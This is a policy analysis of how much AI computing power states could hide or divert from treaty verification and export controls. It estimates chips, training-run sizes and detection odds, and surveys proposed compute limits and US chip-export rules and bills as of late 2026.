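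The scenario's account of how governments trace the chips gives a similar number. According to Hamamoto, the first companies to declare their holdings are those that bought more than 10,000 H100e, worth about $100 million. Within a year, governments have accounted for every company with more than 2,800. They cannot trace about 1% of sales to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners had retired the chips. They later find half of these chips using satellite images. The remaining 0.5% would be 1.4 million H100e out of 280 million, which is very close to the median, although it includes retired chips and chips outside China. The blogger Scott Alexander's introduction to the plan gives a figure of 1.5%, which is close to the top of the range.

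It is less clear how far the estimate allows for detection. The group has said that the 1.5 million figure does not account for detection, but a reader objected that the published range already requires China to avoid leaving unambiguous evidence. Most likely, the range covers evidence from the diversion itself but not the chance that somebody discovers the project later, while it is running. The AI Futures Project makes this distinction in another reply and says that later discovery of a project this size is very likely, though it is less sure of this than of detection by 2040, when the scenario has lie detectors and better monitoring.

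An analyst shouldn't account for later discovery by multiplying the number of chips by the chance of avoiding it. If the chance of discovery were 70%, the project would have a 30% chance of using 1.5 million H100e and a 70% chance of losing most or all of them, and the average of 450,000 would describe neither outcome.

The group's members had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing the scenario, and they still describe their uncertainty about the estimate as substantial.

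### Whether 500,000 chips would be enough

One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100e, a third of the median. One reader noticed that this project seems to need until about 2044 to build superintelligence, while American companies build it in 2031 in the branch with no agreement. The agreement pauses new training runs during 2029. The reader assumed the pause was fully in place by early 2030 and asked why the secret project would need more than ten years to do one year's work.

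The AI Futures Project answered that compute drives progress. About half of the world's 200 million H100e would otherwise go to AI research and development, which is 200 times what the secret project has. The group's rule is that a tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, so one with 200 times less compute would be about 40 times slower. But rival companies would divide the 100 million H100e, and the secret project should be compared with the leading company. If that company had a fifth of the research compute, the secret project would take about 13 times as long, which is close to the time it takes in the scenario. The one-fifth share is only an illustration, and the rule is speculative.

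Better algorithms could close the gap without any more chips. Plan A requires developers to publish nearly all their research, so the secret project would learn of new methods when everyone else did. One reader expects researchers will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another participant replied that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute, so a small project could make little use of it. The AI Futures Project replies that Plan A deliberately slows algorithmic research. Publication discourages companies from investing in methods that competitors could copy, but Romeo Dean has conceded that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation. The group would also have regulators steer research away from new model architectures, which spread as soon as somebody describes them, and towards advances that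 don't spread easily, such as large libraries of training tasks and software designed for particular hardware.

How long the secret project would take to catch up depends heavily on the speed of this progress. Scher and Thiergart cite a threefold annual fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance. At that rate, the project would make up a 200-fold shortage in less than five years, meaning it could then do what all the research compute of 2029 could have done with 2029 methods. If progress were ten times slower, catching up would take 48 years.

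Another reader argued that improvements in hardware and software during a five-year pause would together make a given result 100 to 1,000 times cheaper, so a system that cost $1 billion to train might cost $1 million to $10 million. Figures from earlier sections support this. If chip performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, it grows 3.7-fold in five years. Algorithms improving threefold a year contribute a factor of 243, for a total of about 900. Nearly all of that comes from the algorithms, and if their progress were ten times slower, the total would be about six.

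The secret project would also have to keep its chips working. A critic of the plan believes most AI chips break after about five years of use, which would badly hurt a project that couldn't buy new ones. This figure is the critic's impression, with no data behind it, and nobody in the discussion answered the point. If chips lasted five years on average and failed at a steady rate, about 30,000 of the original 500,000 would still work after 14 years. A single training run would hardly be affected, because only about 5% of the chips would fail in 100 days.

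### A small stock when everyone else stops

The value of hidden chips also depends on how much compute everyone else has. In the Plan A scenario, the world's stock grows to 60 billion H100e by 2034, 40,000 times the median estimate of 1.5 million hidden H100e. Whoever held the hidden chips would have little influence on the balance of power unless they found much better algorithms.

The critic who raised chip lifetimes would instead prefer an agreement to destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the most advanced lithography machines. He expects that if it failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train leading models again. The AI Futures Project considers this proposal possibly as good as Plan A or better, but points out that it makes hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan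 A, but if everyone else had given up their chips, it could spend the 2030s improving its algorithms 10-fold or 100-fold and be a few years away from automating AI research by 2040.

The critic doubts that anyone would attempt unsanctioned training. He thinks the only plausible candidates are the United States and China, and both would have agreed to destroy their own factories because they feared AI. He also puts the chance that espionage would uncover such a project at over 70%, and he expects that the other side would then bomb it. Another participant disagrees about the motive, arguing that each country could still gain an advantage by building a slightly stronger AI than they had agreed. On this view, greater fear of AI might just lead them to agree on a lower limit and then break that one.

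The critic also thinks that Plan A might be more vulnerable to a secret project, because anyone who secretly built a stronger AI could connect it to the huge legal stock of chips and robots. The AI Futures Project has modelled such situations and doesn't think it's obvious which agreement would be safer. Much of this dispute is about how governments would behave, so a better count of the chips would not settle it.

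### What one chip can do in 100 days

The compute needed for a single run is easier to calculate than the progress of a research project. An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second (990 teraFLOP/s). At 40% utilisation, over 100 days of 86,400 seconds each, one chip performs:

**990 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP**

Dividing a compute threshold by this number gives the number of chips needed to reach it. The calculation assumes the chips work together as well as those in a purpose-built cluster, so the efficiency factor is one.

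| Threshold, FLOP | H100s needed for 100 days | Share of 20 million H100e (end of 2025) | Share of 200 million H100e (start of 2029) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.0015% | 0.00015% |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 0.015% | 0.0015% |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 0.15% | 0.015% |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 1.5% | 0.15% |

Even the low end of the Plan A range, 0.1% of the world's compute in 2029, is almost seven times what a run of 10^26 operations needs. The number of chips needed for each threshold stays the same while the world's stock grows, so if 99.9% of chips were traced, the remaining 0.1% could support a larger run in 2029 than today. Governments would have to trace all but about one chip in 700,000 to leave too few untraced chips for a 100-day run of 10^24 operations.

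The same calculation gives the size of the training run that a given stock of chips could complete. A useful comparison is the largest runs with a published estimate, which Epoch AI put at about 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025, roughly its estimate for Grok 4.

| Chips, H100e | Why this number | FLOP in 100 days | Compared with the largest run of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Roughly the smallest site that satellites reliably find | 3.4 × 10^25 | One fifteenth |
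| 500,000 | The secret project in the scenario | 1.7 × 10^27 | 3.4 times |
| 1.5 million | The median Plan A estimate | 5.1 × 10^27 | 10 times |

A single site of 10,000 H100e could therefore complete a training run about 1.5 times the size of GPT-4's and about half the size of GPT-5's. A run of that size would not help anyone catch up with the leading developers, but it would exceed the EU's threshold and far exceed the limit in the strictest proposed ban.

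The comparison with 2025 overstates how competitive the larger stocks would be, because leading developers' runs have grown about fivefold a year. If that growth has continued since mid-2025, the largest runs are now between 3 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^27 operations, about twice what 500,000 H100e could do in 100 days. By the start of 2029 they would reach about 1.4 × 10^29, and the median stock could do less than a twentieth of that. Both figures are extrapolations, and the second assumes that the race continues, which the agreement is supposed to prevent. If other countries did stop training in 2029, the secret project would only have to beat the models that existed when the agreement began.

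### Which factor matters most

The next table starts from 1.5 million H100e running for 100 days at 40% utilisation and full efficiency, which produces 51 times a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Each row changes only one factor. Efficiency appears twice because its range for a legal threshold differs from its range for model quality.

| Factor | Values tried | Multiple of the threshold | Highest ÷ lowest |
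|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP | 5 to 5,100 | 1,000 |
| Share reached | 0.1% to 1.4% of 200 million H100e | 7 to 96 | 14 |
| Time | 30 days to one year | 15 to 187 | 12 |
| Efficiency, for the quality of the model | 0.15 to 0.85 | 8 to 44 | 6 |
| Utilisation | 20% to 60% | 26 to 77 | 3 |
| Efficiency, for a legal threshold | 0.8 to 0.95 | 41 to 49 | 1.2 |

The threshold changes the answer most by far, but negotiators choose it, and the parties will know it once they have signed. Among the factors an analyst has to estimate, the share of chips the actor can reach matters most, though only slightly more than time, and this ranking depends on the Plan A range being about right. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough limit of a million untraced chips was 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If 5% were still possible in 2029, the highest multiple for the share reached would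 be about 340 instead of 96.

No single change brings the result below the threshold. Low values for the share reached, the time and the legal efficiency together would still give about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and the run would fall below the threshold only if utilisation also dropped to 20%. Two low values are enough to reduce the model's quality to about the threshold level, since an actor with 200,000 H100e and an efficiency of 0.15 could produce a model about as good as one from an efficient run of 10^26 operations.

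Even with 1.4% of the world's compute and a whole year, the secret project could perform only about 3.5 × 10^28 operations, a quarter of the extrapolated size of a leading run in 2029. Within the Plan A range, an analyst can therefore be fairly confident that the diverted chips would be enough to exceed most proposed limits but too few to match an unrestricted developer. How much a project of intermediate size could achieve over several years is uncertain, and depends more on algorithms than on anything in the table.

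### The chance of staying hidden

The table leaves out the chance of discovery, which for hidden sites grows with the number of sites. The median stock would fill 15 sites at 100,000 H100e each, the most that Koopmanschap and Barten think an operator might hide in one place, or 150 sites at 10,000 each.

Suppose, for illustration, that each site had a 95% chance of staying hidden for the length of a run, and that investigators who found one site would learn nothing about the others.

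| Sites | H100e, at 10,000 per site | Chance that nobody finds any of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30,000 | 86% |
| 15 | 150,000 | 46% |
| 50 | 500,000 | 8% |
| 150 | 1.5 million | 0.05% |

Three sites would be enough for a run of 10^26 operations, and on these assumptions they would probably escape notice, but a project with 150 sites would almost certainly be discovered. If its operators instead used 15 sites of 100,000 H100e, each ten times larger, the project would have a less than 46% chance of escaping notice, because 46% assumes that larger sites are no easier to find. The assumption that sites are discovered independently could be wrong in either direction. Sites that share staff and suppliers could all be discovered together, which would make a single discovery more damaging but also make it more likely that no site is discovered.

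The group's figure of 1.5 million H100e is therefore best read as the amount China could obtain. The amount it could use with a good chance of going unnoticed is probably much smaller, although still large enough to exceed a low threshold.

### Adding the other routes

The Plan A estimate covers only undeclared compute, so the next table compares it with estimates for unnoticed use and open redirection. The table assumes that China still holds a tenth of the world's AI compute, or 20 million H100e, at the start of 2029.

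| Route | H100e available | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared compute, Plan A median | 1.5 million | 5 × 10^27 |
| Unnoticed use, if inspectors can account for 99% of the work | 200,000 | 7 × 10^26 |
| Unnoticed use, if inspectors can account for 90% | 2 million | 7 × 10^27 |
| Open redirection of half the declared chips | 10 million | 3 × 10^28 |

If measurements at declared sites had a 10% margin of error, about the typical error when an estimator measured only power, China could use more compute there unnoticed than it would gain from the median diversion. Tracing hidden chips more thoroughly would then achieve little until inspectors could also measure declared work better. With a 1% margin, unnoticed use would provide only as much compute as the low end of the Plan A range, and undeclared chips would probably become the larger concern.

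The first and third rows add up to 3.5 million H100e, but one training run couldn't use them all at full efficiency. The unnoticed capacity would be spread in small amounts over many declared sites, and moving updates between those sites and the hidden ones would create traffic that inspectors could see. The two routes would combine more easily for work that needs little communication, such as generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning.

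Open redirection would provide several times as much compute as the other routes combined, even if it used only half of the declared chips. But if other countries stopped the run after ten days, 10 million H100e would have performed about 3 × 10^27 operations, less than a hidden stock of the median estimated size could perform in 100 days.

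## How the estimates shape monitoring rules and export controls

A treaty on AI training needs a limit in FLOP or FLOP/s, and the amount of compute that could escape inspectors affects how low that limit can be set. Export controls need a threshold for chip speed or quantity of computing power, and Americans on both sides of the debate have used counts of smuggled, rented and licensed chips to argue about where to set it.

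### Four proposed limits

The four treaty proposals with numerical limits, which Koopmanschap and Barten compare, all date from 2025. The table lists them by lead author.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Ban on hardware faster than | Lighter rules begin at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10^24 FLOP | none | 10^22 FLOP or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah | 10^25 FLOP | none | none |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |
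| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |

Under the lighter rules, Scher's proposal requires monitoring, while Miotti's and Aguirre's require licensing. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is further training of a finished model.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues want to halt dangerous progress but keep today's safe uses of AI available. Their limit on training compute is below the size of runs developers have already completed, so companies could keep using existing models but couldn't train another on the scale of DeepSeek-V3. The draft would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

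Al Ramiah and colleagues say they aim to build a "pause button". Their limit would have allowed DeepSeek-V3 but ruled out GPT-4. Miotti and Aguirre each proposed a limit about twice as large as the largest run of 2025, which suggests that they wanted to stop the next generation of models without outlawing the current one. If leading runs have kept growing fivefold a year, they are now three or four times that limit.

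Miotti's and Aguirre's proposed speed limits would also require different inspections. At Miotti's limit, a cluster running without pause would need 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to perform 10^27 operations. Seferis and Fist consider a forbidden run of that length harmless, so inspectors could concentrate on the size of clusters. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher. At that speed, a cluster could reach 10^27 operations in 116 days, or about 290 days at 40% utilisation, so inspectors would also have to check what the chips were computing.

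### Where enforcement stops working

Koopmanschap and Barten define the *enforcement breaking point* as the compute threshold, or an equivalent measure such as site size, at which a policy stops being effective. They find no such point for tracking new chips, because a record of where each chip went is useful at any threshold. However, stealing enough chips in transit becomes easier when a violation needs fewer of them. Controls on chip factories would eventually weaken, because a low enough threshold would make a small secret factory worth building. But such a factory would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied, so they expect the search for data centres to fail first.

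Satellite detection is estimated to become unreliable for sites smaller than roughly 10,000 H100e. A site of that size could perform about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Both figures exceed the bans' thresholds of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, so an actor could break either ban from a single site that satellites might well miss.

The same actor would need about 30 such sites for 100 days, or eight for a year, to break a ban at 10^27. A government that managed to hide 100,000 H100e in one place could still reach that limit in just under ten months. The licensing rules that accompany the ban would be much harder to enforce than the ban itself, because they start at 10^25, which takes only about 2,900 H100s for 100 days.

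Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists no policies in either Al Ramiah's or Aguirre's proposal for finding hidden capacity. This is a bigger problem for Al Ramiah and colleagues because their limit is a hundred times lower. They would cap chip production, control exports and track new chips, but none of these measures would uncover a stock of chips hidden before the agreement began.

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend work on both detection and monitoring known chips. They point out that progress on detection may be harder, so research money shouldn't necessarily go mainly there. They also leave open how the other parties would respond to a violation, which matters as much for deterrence as the chance of finding it.

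### Low limits and high limits

A low limit affects many more people. At the contract prices Epoch AI reports for 2025, renting the chips for a 100-day run of 10^27 operations would cost about $1 billion, which few companies or governments could pay. A run of 10^24 would cost about $1 million, which a start-up or a well-funded university group could afford. The 16 H100s at which Scher's monitoring begins fit in two servers. Enforcement also gets more expensive as the limit falls, because more actors can break it.

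A high limit avoids most of these drawbacks but becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose a treaty bans runs of 10^27 operations because of what a model trained with that much compute could do today. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed threefold a year, an equally capable model would need only 3.4 × 10^25 operations after about three years. A developer could then train it in 100 days at a site of about the smallest size that satellites reliably find. IFP thinks training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, in which case the same drop would take about 18 months.

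Negotiators could start with a high limit and lower it as algorithms improve, but the parties would then have to agree to stricter rules every few years, just as those rules became harder to enforce. Starting with a low limit avoids this for a while but burdens small users immediately. The research ban in Scher's draft is meant to slow the decline in the compute needed to train dangerous models, but nobody has measured how much such a ban would slow it. Research also leaves fewer physical traces than a data centre.

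### American rules and bills in late 2026

The United States already has export controls and has changed them repeatedly. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it still had to pass this package.

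| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | Requires licences when data centres rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| H200 rule | Allows case-by-case licences to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 | Issued in January 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Required licences worldwide and capped sales to many countries | Rescinded in November 2026 without ever being enforced |
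| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of the most advanced chips to China | In the defence bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location or inventory checks on exported chips | In the defence bill, not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Tightens controls on chipmaking equipment | In the defence bill, not yet law |
| Remote Access Security Act | Gives the Commerce Department power to license remote access | Passed the House |
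| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pays people who report smuggling | Passed the Senate |
| GAIN AI Act | Would have given American buyers first claim on chips | Dropped from the defence bill in 2025 |

Accounts of the AI OVERWATCH Act differ on how long its ban would last. Eastland says at least 18 months, while Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the updated version as permanent. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that the bill as introduced would give Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences so it could pass a resolution to block them.

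### Rented chips and customer checks

The remote-access rule deals with the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates at about 1 million H100e. Since October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had restricted exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that it was unclear whether this wording covered renting out the chips. Meanwhile, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

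The rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, or TPP. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the limit in H100s is:

**12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 760**

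The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of 750. With that many H100s at 40% utilisation, a company would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about 130 days for a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The limit therefore prevents companies from training frontier models without a licence, but still lets them train models comparable to those near the frontier two years ago.

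ByteDance was reportedly using 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, which have more than a hundred times the permitted capacity. To keep a million H100e below the limit, Chinese companies would have to divide them among more than 1,300 data centres. The rule adds up capacity across data centres that share computing resources or workloads (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), so those sites couldn't share a training run.

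The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that operators already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. A licence is also required when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Without this provision, the company could avoid the limit by paying for the finished model instead of renting the chips.

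Enforcement depends on knowing who the customers are. Exporters have to ask whether a foreign data centre serves Chinese companies and record how the data centre checks their ownership. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. These checks are only as reliable as the ownership records. IFP reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and a cloud customer could also use shell companies to hide its owner.

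Another weakness is the exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those social media companies use. Some of the clusters that run them could probably also train a language model, so somebody would have to check that they kept doing the permitted work.

The legal basis is uncertain too. BIS had previously said that its regulations didn't cover selling computing capacity, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an expansion of the bureau's authority. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered such rentals.

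The AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, also set legal limits on computing power. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), one exception allowed exports without a licence of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. A buyer could have used those chips to perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, which is above Scher's limit and below Al Ramiah's. American officials were therefore willing to allow unlicensed exports of enough compute to break the strictest treaty proposal.

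### Smuggling and chip location checks

Politicians have mostly argued for tighter controls by citing individual smuggling cases rather than estimates of the total, such as Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites a congressional report on DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips and charges against alleged smugglers as motives for the bill. Senator Rounds's office supported the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act by pointing to at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the implied minimum of $800 million would buy about 45,000 H100e, or 7% of Epoch AI's median. Politicians can make the case for enforcement without the larger estimate, but they need it to judge how much enforcement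 would be worthwhile.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. IFP had recommended checking each chip's location by its response time, which it said would need no extra hardware. As an incentive, it also proposed stricter rules for exporting chips without location checks to countries where smuggling is common.

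An industry group that includes Nvidia had called location tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But at the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for government audits. This makes the claim of infeasibility much harder to defend, at least for customers who cooperate, but the system may not work against an owner who tampers with it. A tracking mandate for future exports also wouldn't locate the chips already in China, so it could slow the growth of the hidden stock but not reduce it.

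The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected after a successful case. A $1 billion fine, the amount IFP says the government was considering for TSMC, would earn an informant $100 million to $300 million. For an employee at a server company or a broker, that could easily outweigh the risk of speaking up. Fines would also go into a fund for the programme, so its budget would depend on smuggling that investigators had already proved, and would stay small if most smuggling remained hidden.

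### The disputes over the H20 and H200

In 2025, IFP argued from a count of chips that an apparently legal sale of H20s to China probably broke American export rules. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. The rules already prohibited exports to China for use in a "supercomputer" above a performance threshold, which IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one facility would reach. To stay below the threshold, the buyers would have needed to spread the chips across almost 500 data centres. IFP thought this unlikely, because AI data centres benefit so much from scale.

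This argument was strong because it would still hold if the order were half as large. IFP's evidence of a past violation was weaker. IFP calculated that Tencent would have needed at least four months to train one of its models on a legal cluster of H20s, and concluded that the company had probably used a larger one. But large runs often last two to four months, so Tencent could have used a legal cluster. Soon after IFP published its analysis, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told the company that exporting H20s violated the supercomputer rule.

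The dispute also shows that the measured size of the order depends on the unit. IFP counted chips when it described the order as more than six times the size of Colossus, then the largest AI cluster in the world. At 0.15 H100e each, 1.3 million H20s are about 195,000 H100e, or roughly one Colossus. For inference, IFP rates an H20 as 20% faster than an H100, which would make the order equivalent to almost 1.6 million H100s. An estimate of how many users the order could serve would therefore put it at eight times the size that an estimate of how much training it would allow does. This is why IFP wanted BIS to control memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic speed.

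The policy then reversed twice. etn.se's *America First för AI-chip* reports that in August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of the value of their AI chip sales to China in return for permission to export the chips. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China, with 25% going to the government.

The H200 rule caps exports at half the volume of the same product shipped to American customers. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this would allow between 787,000 and 1 million H200s. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so a million would increase the compute inside China by more than half, from 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, based on ChinaTalk's figures. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according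 to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. Those chips would provide more compute than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled in the previous two years. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since said that it has stopped selling H200s to China.

Exporters also have to certify that the sales won't reduce supply to American customers. The GAIN AI Act would have required a similar certification. Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips* reports that the Act's opponents played down the risk of shortages and warned that strict controls would drive foreign buyers to Chinese technology.

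IFP examined whether selling H200s to China would take chips from Americans. It found only weak evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock would reduce American supply, since sales of Hopper chips outside China had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Producing new H200s could reduce it, however, because they use the same scarce memory as the newer B200. IFP calculates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, in which case American customers would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

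That ratio holds only if memory makers can't increase supply at all, and it applies only to newly made chips. Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 and made another 250,000 in early 2026. The existing stock could therefore have filled most of the permitted volume with little harm to American buyers. For those chips, the decision depended mainly on how much the extra compute would help China.

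### What the Institute for Progress recommends

In a later report on automated AI research, IFP, short for the Institute for Progress, estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but that the United States has access to only about ten times as much. It attributes the difference to four gaps in the controls:

- The government has approved sales of powerful chips such as the H200.
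- It has done too little to stop smuggling.
- It doesn't enforce rules that limit what foundries such as TSMC make for companies that may be fronts for Chinese buyers.
- It has let Chinese companies rent the best American chips through cloud services.

IFP cites a White House claim that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, on Nvidia GB300s rented in Thailand. The remote-access rule addresses the gap for rented chips, but it came out after IFP made its recommendations. To close the other gaps, IFP wants Congress to pass the AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts and BIS to use its existing powers.

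It argues that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the American advantage well above 100 to 1. But Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's counts imply a current advantage of between five and eight to one, depending on whether China's total includes rented chips. Even if China received no more chips, the United States would need 180 million H100e to have 100 times the 1.8 million already in China, and at recent rates of growth it would reach that total around the end of 2028.

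IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and what they use it for. It compares this to tracking nuclear material in support of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agencies would combine intercepted communications, informants, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply chain.

Inspections of declared data centres are of little use if the other side might have large undeclared ones. IFP expects that governments may want an agreement before the technology for verifying it is ready, since by some optimistic estimates barely 50 people in the world work on that technology. Intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the verification.

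Under IFP's proposed chip registry, chipmakers would keep track of their customers and BIS would collect the records. This could reveal the owners of many of the 3.4 million H100e that Epoch AI lists under "Other", which would reduce uncertainty about how many chips are really missing. However, the registry and the export bans partly work against each other. Licensed sales to Chinese companies add to China's compute, but they leave a record of the buyer. Banning those sales gives the companies a reason to buy from smugglers, who don't keep records for BIS.

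### Whether such uncertain estimates can justify strict rules

Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a claim that the AI OVERWATCH Act would weaken the president's position against China. The wide range of the estimates is another argument against strict controls.

The highest value in Epoch AI's range for smuggling is more than five times the lowest, and earlier forecasters were wrong by far more. A location requirement would affect every exported chip, and a treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP would affect thousands of harmless users. On this view, a government should have better evidence before it imposes either rule.

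A range of estimates can show which measures to take first only if the order stays the same throughout the range. The three main ways Chinese companies could get American compute rank differently in different parts of the range.

| Route | Range, H100e | Measure aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 0.8 to 1 million | Refusing licences |
| Chips rented abroad | 0.6 to 1.8 million | Remote-access rule |
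| Smuggled chips, 2024 and 2025 | 0.3 to 1.6 million | Location checks |

Any of the three sources of chips could be the largest, so the certainty of each measure's effect is a better basis for ranking the measures than size alone. The government knows exactly how many H200s it has licensed and can stop the sales without estimating anything. Rented chips are harder to count, but many are in large clusters whose operators need American hardware and so have a reason to comply. Smuggled chips are the hardest to reach, because location checks apply only to new exports and smugglers would try to defeat them.

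A government can also check whether a measure would be worth its cost at the low end of the range. At the Supermicro price, even 290,000 smuggled H100e would be worth about $5 billion, so a location check that needs no new hardware would probably be justified whatever the true total. Closing a region to American chips would cost much more, and the case for it could depend on whether the total was nearer 300,000 or 1.6 million.

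How much the uncertainty matters for a treaty depends on its limit on training compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, which would let a secret project perform between 7 × 10^26 and 10^28 operations in 100 days. Even the low end is 700 times a limit of 10^24 operations, so negotiators don't need a better estimate to know that tracing chips wouldn't be enough to enforce that limit. A limit of 10^27 falls inside the range, so a more accurate count could determine whether the hidden chips were enough to break the agreement.
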